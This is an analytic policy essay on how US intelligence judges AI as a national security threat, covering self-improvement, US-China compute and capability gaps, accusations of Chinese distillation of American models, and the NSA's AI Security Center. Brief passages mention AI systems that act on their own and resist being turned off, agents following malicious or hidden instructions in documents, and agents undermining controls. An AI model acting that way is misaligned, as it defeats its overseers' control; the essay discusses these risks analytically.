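The first step has partly happened. Rhodium Group notes that AI laboratories have used AI for years to write code and make their chips run more efficiently. But its analysts judge that full self-improvement "is not yet possible but may be nearing", and they see self-improvement as a spectrum with no single threshold. Rhodium studies China's economy and technology policy, and its judgment is not based on a test. It is consistent with the situation in 2026, when AI does a growing share of the work but people still choose what to investigate and supply the money and chips.

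AI can do much of the research on new models without causing progress to keep accelerating by itself. Suppose a laboratory needs ten months to develop a model and spends half of that time writing code and half waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. AI that writes code ten times faster cuts the coding from five months to two weeks, but the project still takes five and a half months, so it goes less than twice as fast. Even instant coding would leave five months of experiments. For progress to keep accelerating by itself, AI would also have to reduce the number of experiments, make each one use less computing time, or help produce many more chips. The fact that AI writes most of a laboratory's code is therefore weaker evidence for the decisive view than it sounds.

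The second step, that a small lead grows, doesn't automatically follow from the first. Suppose a Chinese laboratory reaches each level of ability six months after an American one. If both improve by 10 points a month on some test, the American laboratory stays 60 points ahead. If AI-run research raises the pace to 50 points a month, first at the American laboratory and six months later at the Chinese one, the gap grows to 300 points, even though the Chinese laboratory is still six months behind.

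So a constant delay can become more dangerous as progress speeds up, which is the strongest reason to take the decisive view seriously. But the advantage would last only if progress kept accelerating or the leader used those six months to stop its rival from catching up. It would shrink if progress slowed for everyone, or if the Chinese laboratory could copy the new methods, steal the model or learn from its outputs.

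Compute affects how large the lead is to start with. Rhodium Group compared all the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad, and estimated the ratio under two US policies:

| US policy | Peak or estimate for 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent US compute through big American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
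| Enforce limits on renting and smuggling, and withdraw licences to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The United States keeps more compute than China through 2030 in every scenario. But China's chip production could matter as much as American policy. Strict controls combined with fast Chinese production give the same ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2030 as looser controls combined with slow production. These scenarios are not forecasts. National totals can also mislead, because Beijing could concentrate its smaller supply in one laboratory while American companies divided theirs among many.

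The estimates also show that good intelligence would help most on Chinese chip production. Under strict controls, the estimated advantage in 2030 ranges between 5 to 1 and 17 to 1 solely because that production is uncertain. The public assessments used to include a judgment on Chinese chipmaking, but ODNI dropped it in 2026. A president would want that judgment whether AI was decisive or only very useful.

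The third step, from better AI to power that rivals can't match, has the least evidence. Mitre gave the example of AI so good at finding weaknesses in computer systems that it could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving an enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace. That would be an enormous advantage, but a nuclear-armed enemy would still have its missiles, and might threaten to use them, unless AI could disable those too. A supporter of the decisive view could reply that AI may also help find submarines and mobile launchers, which survive by hiding. Mitre listed the contest between hiders and finders among those that AGI could upset.

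Recent wars give some reason to doubt that one side could keep such an advantage for long. ODNI describes how drones and autonomous weapons in Ukraine have led both armies to devise new measures and countermeasures within weeks. It also noted that armies in a long war can't keep replacing expensive weapons that are slow to build, and that some have made up for crude weapons with greater numbers. A country with brilliant AI designs would still need factories, materials and trained soldiers. On the other hand, a lead in software would be easier to hide than the drones in Ukraine, which both sides could see and copy, so a rival might not know what it had to copy.

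History also suggests that using a technology well matters more than inventing it first. Mitre made this point, citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who studied how military innovations spread. If the same applies to AI, the winner may be the country whose armed forces and companies reorganise around it fastest, even if another country had the best model first. Those who see AI as decisive can respond that AGI, unlike earlier inventions, could do much of the reorganising itself. No evidence from 2026 settles whether that would be enough.

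The argument's final step, that a rival's timetable should be the first question for intelligence, doesn't require certainty about the earlier steps. Suppose analysts saw a 10 percent chance that a rival would gain a decisive lead within five years. The agencies' scale calls that "very unlikely", but the military stakes would still justify a large intelligence effort. But the same reasoning applies to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so it supports giving AI a high priority without proving that AI should come first.

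Both sides can accept that AI speeds up research and that China is the strongest competitor. The evidence suggests that they disagree mainly about whether full self-improvement would give the leader a decisive advantage or whether its effects would spread gradually. Rhodium Group calls this "the fundamental question".

### AI as a boost to every other threat

A middle view is that AI may make other threats worse, rather than being a separate threat or the only one that matters. Criminals could use it to write more convincing messages, hackers could find weaknesses faster, and weaker armies could choose targets as quickly as strong ones. On targeting, ODNI says that drones make real-time surveillance and targeting achievable "for many militaries", especially when combined with commercial satellite images and AI.

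For the coming year, the view that AI is one threat among many has better support than the view that it is decisive. It doesn't depend on AI building its own successors or on one country's lead growing. It also fits how the agencies already work, because an analyst who follows North Korean hackers can ask what AI adds to their abilities.

Determining whether AI is decisive or one threat among many would require a different kind of assessment from the one ODNI published in 2026. The sections on cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction would discuss AI, and analysts would say how much difference it made to each. For instance, they could explain whether AI contributed to ransomware groups' shift to faster and more numerous attacks, which ODNI reports without giving a technological cause.

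This approach also has weaknesses. If AI made ten threats slightly worse, each analyst might report a small change and nobody might notice how large the total was. Analysts who always start from an existing enemy could also miss a new one, such as a small group that previously lacked the skill to do serious damage, or an AI system beyond anyone's control. And the middle view gives analysts no warning of when AI will go from boosting other threats to deciding who wins.

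### Planning without a forecast

Mitre tried to show how a government could prepare for AGI without first settling when it will arrive. His March 2025 testimony drew on a paper he had written with Joel Predd, a RAND colleague. He asked the senators to imagine that a leading laboratory announced a model that could, "at the touch of a button", do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He argued that this was plausible enough, and the consequences serious enough, for the government to decide in advance what it would do.

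He then described five problems that AGI could create. He didn't turn them into questions for intelligence agencies, but each suggests a different one:

| Problem | What could happen | A question for intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One country suddenly gains a decisive military capability | Is a rival close to one, and could the United States defend against it? |
| Systemic shifts | AGI changes the balance between countries as armies and economies adopt it | How fast are foreign armed forces putting AI to use? |
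| Empowered nonexperts | AI guides people without special training through making dangerous weapons | Which groups are trying, and what still stops them? |
| Artificial entities | An AI system acts on its own and resists attempts to turn it off | Has a foreign laboratory lost control of a system, and would it admit it? |
| Instability | Countries race for AGI, misread each other and act too soon | What do foreign leaders believe about American progress? |

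Only the wonder weapon closely fits the view that AI is decisive. The shift in national power could be just as large, but it would depend on adoption as well as on who developed the technology first. The threat from nonexperts using AI fits the middle view. The risk of instability is one of the best arguments against issuing warnings too readily. A system that acts on its own is hard to fit into any assessment organised around foreign governments, because even the government of the country where it originated might not have anticipated its actions.

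The list of questions is more useful to the agencies than an argument about whether AI is "decisive", because it would keep them from putting all their effort into one scenario and most of the questions would be worth answering even if AGI were 20 years away. A good answer to the question about foreign leaders' beliefs might also prevent the false alarm that opponents of the decisive view fear.

But Mitre gave no probabilities and didn't say which problem was most urgent. He offered the list as a way to check whether a defence strategy had covered the main dangers. ODNI needs at least a rough idea of how likely each problem is to decide how many analysts to assign to it. RAND has continued the work through its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which uses research and games to study whether AGI-based capabilities would be feasible and effective. That could help ODNI estimate likelihoods,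 although a game shows how people might react to an event and not how likely the event is.

### What would change each side's mind

The decisive view would become much stronger if a laboratory's models built a better successor with no human help, and that successor then did the same in less time. The second step matters more, and the time between generations would have to keep falling without a matching rise in chips and spending, because extra chips alone could explain a speedup. The view would also gain support if followers fell more months behind the leader, and not only further behind in test scores, despite having access to published research.

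The view that AI is one threat among many would be more plausible if laboratories automated nearly all of their research and progress hardly sped up, because that would mean chips, experiments or something else was holding it back. It would also be more plausible if Chinese companies kept catching up within a few months with a fraction of the compute, which would be evidence against a lasting lead. The same is true if rivals learned to counter a new AI weapon or method of attack within weeks, as the armies in Ukraine have done with drones.

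The middle view would gain support if analysts found that AI let weaker states, criminals and untrained people do things they couldn't do before, while the balance between the United States and China stayed about the same. Analysts would need to compare similar groups with and without AI, because a gang that uses AI and steals more money might have become better at stealing for other reasons.

If the United States is ahead, the first evidence of AI building its own successors will probably come from an American company. Because the agencies are limited in collecting intelligence about US companies, they may learn about it only when the company announces it. They can more freely study whether a Chinese laboratory is close behind.

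## What the agencies say about China's AI, and how far behind it is

US intelligence leaders have publicly described how close China is to the US in AI mostly with adjectives, calling the threat "existential" and the competition "hot". Their statements also tend to conflate four questions: how good China's best models are, how widely the country uses AI, what its armed forces do with it, and whether its leaders are trying to build AGI. A country could have weaker models than its rival but use AI more widely, without trying to build AGI.

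### Speeches and interviews

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, called China "the existential threat to American security" in an interview for Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025). He said the agency's priority was to help US companies maintain "a decisive technological advantage" in AI, chips, biotechnology and batteries. Ellis presumably thought the United States was ahead, since he spoke of maintaining an advantage.

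CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) said on 30 June, in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, that he doesn't "speak publicly very often". He also compared the capabilities of frontier models to "digital nuclear weapons", according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. Less than three weeks earlier, Washington had forced Anthropic to cut off access to its two most powerful models, and Ratcliffe was in effect defending that policy. His comparison is evidence of how dangerous he thinks such models are, but it isn't evidence that China has one.

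In July, at a defence summit in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, he said Western technology was still ahead and had to stay there, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Chine : les USA veulent préserver leur avance technologique* (2026). Ámbito's *El director de la CIA explicó la estrategia*, which appears to cover the same event, adds that he contrasted China, which competes everywhere, with Russia, which has to choose where to compete. Neither report gives the size of the Western lead.

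In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Augusta that China "has its hands in most every national security priority" and that "it's a hot competition". Breaking Defense's *‘Hot competition’: NSA deputy sounds alarm on China threat, AI race* shows that he was talking about Greenland, the Korean Peninsula and Chinese help for Russia and Iran, so the phrase is not an NSA judgment of how Chinese models compare with American ones. He discussed AI separately, saying that adversaries were investing in it to penetrate US networks and that whoever integrated AI into their work would have "an immense advantage".

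On 8 September, Ellis said the outcome of the contest would depend on "who has the superior technology", according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*. Kosiba focused on adoption instead. If China had weaker models but used them in every factory and headquarters, the United States would be winning by Ellis's standard and perhaps losing by Kosiba's.

Speeches aren't analytic products, so the agencies' rules on likelihood and sources don't cover them. All three men were also asking for something. Ellis wanted more technical staff, Kosiba wanted closer work with industry, and Ratcliffe wanted officials to get frontier models faster. They may still be right, but outsiders need measurements to check their claims.

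Ellis also said that Chinese companies working on AI, chips and biotechnology were legitimate targets for spying because the private sector holds valuable information about these technologies, according to Digi24's *China, desemnată oficial țintă pentru spionajul american. Anunțul adjunctului CIA*. China reacted angrily, as CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) reported.

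### The accusation of copying

The NSA, CISA and FBI published a far more detailed statement about Chinese AI on the same day, 8 September 2026. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies of copying the abilities of American models. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps defend government networks and critical infrastructure, and is not one of the 18 intelligence organisations.

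Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. For example, a company that wants its model to write better code can send a stronger model many programming problems and save the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It then throws out the bad answers, sometimes using the stronger model to judge them, and trains its own model to produce the good ones. The company doesn't need to break into anything or see the stronger model's parameters, and it saves money because a competitor has already paid for the research that made those answers possible.

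The agencies also described how Chinese companies get around American AI companies' restrictions on access from China. Middlemen known as "transfer stations" pass on requests and hide where they come from. The Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among developers, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Signs of this include accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

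The agencies made these specific accusations:

| Company | Period | Some of the US models | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, GPT-5, Grok 4 | Legal work, writing and question answering, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 | Coding and mathematics, for its Kimi models |
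| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, GPT-5 | Coding, customer service, and image and character creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning and coding, for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Coding and multi-step tasks, for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

There is good public evidence that large-scale copying took place, though most of it comes from the American companies. According to Lawfare, in February 2026 Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries. Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with President Trump, told a House committee that MiniMax made more than 13 million of the exchanges with Claude (*China’s Illicit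 Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, 2026). In April the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation in a memo (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

An American company's logs can show that linked accounts sent Claude a million coding questions, but not that Moonshot used the answers to train Kimi K3. To know that, the agencies would need a source inside Moonshot, intercepted messages or telling similarities between the two models. Their passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills, but include no logs, documents or sample outputs that an outsider could check. The agencies may be protecting an excellent source or relying on inferences from the American companies' complaints.

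The dates for DeepSeek don't fit either. The agencies listed twelve American models that they said DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of the twelve came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, which is late for "mid-2025". DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions. The mismatch doesn't refute the main accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the details.

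The agencies' most ambitious claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is weak evidence. The six companies extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while frontier models train on trillions. The copied material could still matter a great deal, because a fairly small set of excellent examples can teach a nearly finished model to reason or use tools.

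Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told the same House committee that distillation campaigns "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. He argued that distillation can improve a model only up to a point, and that American researchers recognise that Chinese laboratories have made real innovations. For example, DeepSeek designed a way of handling text that needs less computing and memory, and Z.AI then adopted it.

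Mahmood agreed that the effect of distillation is "hard to estimate", but he thought the steady lag of Chinese models behind American ones pointed to copying, because independent research would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. But Chinese laboratories could also stay a steady distance behind by reading published research. The average lag he cited goes back to 2023, while the agencies trace the distillation campaigns only to "at least late 2024".

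The agencies advised American companies to give suspected copiers subtly worse answers, which may provide a better test of how important distillation is. If the companies do so and Chinese models keep improving just as fast, distillation was probably less important than the agencies believe. A slowdown would support the agencies' claim, unless chip controls tightened at the same time.

The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" (55 to 80 percent) aware of the copying, which is a much weaker charge than directing it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by Beijing.

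American companies use distillation too. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI has said that Elon Musk admitted in court to using its outputs to train models at his company xAI. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, and object to the scale, the evasion and the breaches of the companies' terms. But their list for Moonshot includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download, so Moonshot needed no proxy or false account to use it.

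### How good China's best models are

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 persuaded many Americans that the gap between American and Chinese AI was smaller than they had thought. Researchers usually measure the gap in months, by finding when an American model first matched a Chinese model's score on a test.

| Estimate | Date | Lag | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by Mahmood | January 2026 | 7 months | Chinese models, average since 2023 |
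| Chan | April 2026 | "Several months or more" | China's top models, overall performance |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months | Open-weight models |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Cyber tasks |

Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress, and the UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models. Their figures support Ratcliffe's claim that the West is ahead, and suggest the lead is months rather than years.

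The January figure of seven months is an average over several years. The May figure of four months covers open-weight models, some of which are not Chinese, and leaves out China's closed models. The two figures therefore don't show that the lag shrank between January and May.

Even for a single model, the estimated gap can depend on the test. Suppose a Chinese model comes out in September. On a test of short coding problems, it matches the best American score from July, so it is two months behind. On a test of projects that take days, it matches only the best American score from January, so it is eight months behind. Both figures are correct, and an official could cite whichever one suited their argument.

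Something similar happened on 11 February 2026, when the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, released GLM-5. It scored just behind GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on popular coding tests, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Those two models came out in the last two months of 2025, so the gap on these tests looked like roughly three months, about half of Epoch's long-run average.

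A lag in months can also exaggerate the gap when scores are near the top of a test. If the best American score rises from 95 to 97 over ten months, a Chinese model that scores 95 at the end of that period is ten months behind, although the difference may hardly matter in practice.

Copying American models can make the gap look smaller than it is. *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports Kratsios's view that distilled models can appear to match American ones but don't reproduce their full capabilities. A model trained on another model's answers may do well on familiar kinds of questions and worse on unfamiliar work. New tests with secret questions would measure the gap better.

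Unreleased models cause a similar error. Outsiders normally date an American model from its public release, but the company may have had it for months by then. In 2026 the US government also restricted the release of some of the strongest models. If American companies hold back more of their best models while Chinese companies release theirs, the measured gap will shrink even if the real gap doesn't.

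Whether the lag lasts depends partly on chips, and ODNI has stopped publishing its judgment on them. Chan says China's main near-term bottleneck remains producing advanced chips in large numbers with older machines. Its chipmakers hope to increase annual output from 20,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) to 100,000 within one or two years. Chinese chips made up 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90 percent or more before 2023. The Chinese share measures independence better than strength, since it would rise even if China only bought fewer American chips.

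The think tank CNAS argues that people pay too much attention to the lag. In its view, security depends on what Chinese systems can do, since a model that can run a cyber campaign on its own is dangerous whether or not an American model is better. CNAS also warns that rankings cause "complacency when the U.S. lead grows and defeatism when the gap narrows".

The CNAS report covers seven developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Five of them are among the six that the agencies accused of distillation. The report groups the dangers into military and cyber power, control of information, and economic dependence. It separates harm that the Chinese state causes deliberately from harm that follows when Chinese models spread around the world, which could happen even if Beijing did nothing.

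By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models. One found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. CNAS wants such results within 72 hours of a model's release. It also wants a classified testing program at the Energy Department.

CNAS is right that a lag alone doesn't measure danger, but the agencies need to know the lag as well as what the models can do. If an American model becomes able to break into power grids and Chinese models are about six months behind on cyber tasks, defenders have perhaps six months to prepare. The lead also affects the danger, because defenders with better AI may find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use them.

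### How widely China uses AI

China looks stronger in adoption than in the quality of its best models, although the evidence is patchy. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Developers have also based more new models on Chinese models than on American ones. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese models are popular partly because they are cheap or free, while most of the best American ones are closed and cost money.

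Downloads are a poor measure of use. A developer may download a model ten times and never use it, and a company that serves millions of people with a model may download it only once. People who use closed American models don't download them. American companies earn far more from their models than Chinese companies do, as Chan acknowledges, which suggests that customers find the American models worth paying for.

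Inside China, Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot passed 50 million daily users during the Lunar New Year holiday of 2026, according to CNAS. But the big technology companies were building their chatbots into holiday giveaways, so the figure may reflect the promotion more than lasting habits. Chan also points to robotics, where China's manufacturing helps. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, which is evidence of factory capacity but doesn't show how much useful work the robots do.

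The agencies could help by publishing how many Chinese factories, hospitals and government offices regularly use AI, and for what. Without such figures, nobody can tell from the public record whether China is gaining the "immense advantage" that Kosiba described.

### What China's armed forces do with AI

Officials have published the least on this topic, even though secret intelligence should add the most here. Kosiba said that Chinese companies had given Iran intelligence from maps and satellite images to help it hit American bases. The Washington Post had reported in April 2026 that Chinese firms, some with military links, were using AI to analyse commercially available data and track US forces. Breaking Defense reported that US officials disagreed about how much of a threat this was. China's foreign ministry called the use of such imagery routine market practice.

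The case shows that AI can help turn public data into military intelligence, but it concerns companies and is little evidence of what China's own armed forces can do. Mahmood went further and told Congress that Iran had used weapons "powered by Chinese AI technology" against Americans. The headline of the Washington Post article he cited makes a different and weaker claim, that Chinese firms were marketing intelligence on US forces.

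The September advisory also warned that advances in Chinese models could improve China's military and cyberattack capabilities, according to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*. Ellis was more definite, saying that AI had cut the work of a cyberattack from hundreds of hours to hours or minutes, but he was describing attackers in general, and a Chinese hacker might use an American model.

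China's armed forces don't need their own laboratory to get good models, because they can download the country's best open-weight ones and run them on closed military networks. The lag of China's civilian models therefore gives a rough idea of what is available to the military, but little idea of what it has made work. Contracts and research papers can show what a military wants, but only exercises, operations or inside sources can show whether commanders trust a system and whether it keeps working when an enemy jams radio communications.

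### Whether Beijing seeks AGI

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology that improves the rest of the economy, and that AGI is not their goal. He cited China's 2017 AI plan and its newer "AI Plus" initiative, which are meant to put AI into manufacturing, health care, research, education and government services. He acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI, but he thought the government and most of the industry were more interested in efficiency, adoption and robots.

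Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who have examined Chinese plans and laboratories, argue that using AI in factories and cities can itself be a route to AGI, because the systems learn from the real world as well as from text. Chan takes China's investment in robots as evidence of other priorities, but if the CSET researchers are right, it could be part of an AGI strategy.

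Mahmood claims that China wants to overtake the United States in AI by 2030, a goal that resembles the one in the threat assessments. He is sometimes grouped with those who think Beijing is racing to AGI, but his claim is compatible with Chan's view, because a government can want to lead the world in AI without caring about AGI.

In April 2023 the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior Communist Party leaders, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators render the phrase as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The first translation supports CSET's view and the second supports Chan's, so without a budget or a technical target the phrase is weak evidence for either.

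What the government and the laboratories do is more informative:

| Evidence | If leaders seek AGI | If they mainly want AI in wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Government plans | Name AGI as a goal, with money and technical targets | Set targets for industries and public services |
| Scarce chips | Go mostly to one or two laboratories | Go to many companies and uses |
| The best models | Laboratories keep them secret | Laboratories release them |

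By these tests, the public evidence of 2026 supports Chan's view. The plans he describes are about putting AI to use. Chinese start-ups are short of chips and money, which would be odd if the state were relying on them in a race to AGI. Chinese companies also release many of their best models as open weights, which a government in such a race would have reason to prevent. The latest Five-Year Plan lists AI as the top "frontier technology", ahead of quantum computing and fusion, but that is consistent with both readings.

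The evidence is weaker on what China will do next. Laboratories may release their models to win customers, and stop when they have something more valuable. A secret program also might not appear in public plans. Chan himself attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital. If Chinese factories end the chip shortage, leaders who now prefer cheap and useful AI might decide to pursue AGI as well.

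DeepSeek or Alibaba could also get there first without any such decision. Their ambitions matter even if Chan is right about the government, because Beijing could take control of a successful project at a late stage. The agencies would need to watch the companies' research as closely as Beijing's plans.

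## The case that the agencies can judge AI claims

Secrets from a Chinese laboratory are of little use if nobody in the agencies can tell a real advance from an exaggerated one. How hard that is depends on the claim, as these invented examples show:

| Claim | How to check it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model can break into a power company's network" | Let the model attack a copy of such a network | Hackers, whom the NSA already employs |
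| "We trained our model on only 2,000 chips" | Calculate how much computing the training needed, and look for secret reporting on chip purchases | Engineers who have trained large models, with help from spies |
| "We will have AGI by 2028" | List what would have to happen first, and watch for it | Nobody reliably, though researchers can help with the list |

The agencies have their best case on what a model can do today and their worst on when AGI will arrive.

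### The NSA's AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, the NSA's outgoing director, announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023 (Associated Press, *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia*, 2023). An NSA study had identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center*. The centre brought together the agency's existing work on AI security, and Nakasone wanted it to cooperate with companies, universities, the national laboratories and some foreign partners (U.S. Army, *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*). It belongs to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the part of the NSA that works with private industry. The NSA says on its web page that the centre's goal is to "defend the Nation's AI through Intel-Driven collaboration".

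Congress gave the centre a legal basis at the end of 2024, in section 6504 of the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2025. The section, in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), requires the centre to develop guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence" and to promote the secure use of AI by the defence industry and by the people who run national security computer systems. Counter-AI means extracting information about how an AI system behaves, or learning to manipulate it, to undermine its security. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a document that an AI assistant will read. The NSA's director can also give the centre any other function he considers appropriate. He can't close the centre until three years after the act became law, and he must first send Congress a report explaining why.

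An earlier Senate version would have given the centre a research test bed and let qualified researchers access companies' proprietary models, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. Congress left both out of the final section, though a pending intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would provide a test bed.

The centre's publications are about security. Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions* (2024) reported that the centre issued its first unclassified guidance that year, on deploying AI systems safely. In October 2026 it helped write ten voluntary practices for AI developers to follow when their agents act without instruction and undermine the controls on them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as watching for unexpected activity,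 shutting it down and confirming that the system is contained before work resumes. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency.) The article uses the centre's present name, the Super Intelligence Security Center, which comes from the executive order of 29 September 2026 and so isn't evidence of a new mission.

The centre has published no analysis of foreign AI, and section 6504 doesn't require any. When Nakasone said the centre would be the NSA's "focal point for leveraging foreign intelligence insights", he meant using intelligence to protect American systems. Still, the centre's work could help analysts in two ways.

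First, defenders learn what attackers want. If fake accounts linked to a Chinese company stop asking an American model about mathematics and start asking it to plan long software projects, the company is probably struggling with such projects. American companies see those requests first, so the centre's value to analysts depends on how much the companies tell it. In June 2026 President Trump instructed the NSA and other agencies to partner with willing companies through the centre. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence and testing models together.

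Second, counter-AI skills also work on foreign models. A specialist who knows how outsiders extract information from an American model can use the same methods on a Chinese one to learn about its training or weaknesses. The director could assign this work to the centre under current law, but outsiders can't tell whether he has.

### What two presidents asked for

President Biden's national security memorandum on AI of 24 October 2024 (NSM-25) gave the NSA a task much closer to judging AI claims. The agency was to use the centre to develop rapid, classified tests of how much AI models could help with cyberattacks. The Energy Department got a similar task for nuclear and radiological risks. Biden also stressed human rights, civil liberties and privacy, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, in which the privacy group EPIC criticises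 the memorandum that followed.

Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old one "an outdated document" that burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates". But Trump still wanted classified cyber tests, and three days earlier he had ordered the NSA and two other parts of government to develop a secret way of measuring models' cyber abilities. If the NSA had already built the tests Biden wanted, it could reuse them for this.

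The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, between the two memorandums. In it, the administration asked the agencies to recruit leading AI researchers and collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. It also asked the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare how far American and foreign national security organisations had adopted AI. This would be a net assessment, which the agencies seldom make, but it would compare adoption rather than the best models.

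| Task | First request | Latest order | Public evidence of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models' cyber abilities in secret | Biden's memorandum, 2024 | Executive order, 2 June 2026 | The White House said the framework was complete by its August deadline |
| Recruit AI experts | Action Plan, 2025 | Trump's memorandum, 5 June 2026 | New hiring orders, but no figures for people hired |
| Study foreign AI | Action Plan, 2025 | Trump's memorandum, 5 June 2026 | The September accusation that Chinese companies copy American models |
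| Compare AI adoption with rivals | Action Plan, 2025 | Action Plan, 2025 | Any results would probably be secret |
| Add AI to plans for handling cyber incidents | Action Plan, 2025 | Action Plan, 2025 | The ten practices of October 2026 |

The instruction on foreign AI may matter most for analysts. Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis" of foreign AI, from chips and data to applications and government policy. Agencies rank topics to decide what to collect, so a presidential order should bring analysts more material. The order alone can't make them better at understanding that material, so Trump also ordered a training course, due in early October 2026, to keep national security staff informed about what the latest AI can and can't do.

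The cyber tests are the best evidence of the agencies' technical skill, but the government keeps nearly everything about them secret. Under the White House order, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers who decline to share a model early still can't opt out of the NSA's measurements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the government might miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out or 30 days proved too short. It also found that the order left unclear who would do the technical work and with what resources.

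In August the White House said the framework was complete but wouldn't say what was in it, The Next Web reported. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Only a select group of companies would get the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). A lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy later produced 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

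The NSA has a good reason to hide its test questions, because high scores would mean little if developers could train their models on the questions. That doesn't justify hiding how the tests work or how often they have been right. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should judge AI's high-stakes outputs on "verifiable evidence" and not on faith in institutions alone. The same standard would suit the NSA's tests. Public results may also be getting scarcer. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raises reports that officials had told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

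### What the agencies have done with frontier models

The NSA was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, which cites an Axios report based on two sources. Anthropic had given the model to only about 40 organisations because it was so good at hacking. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which was trying to stop buying from Anthropic at the time, so the agency must have wanted the model badly.

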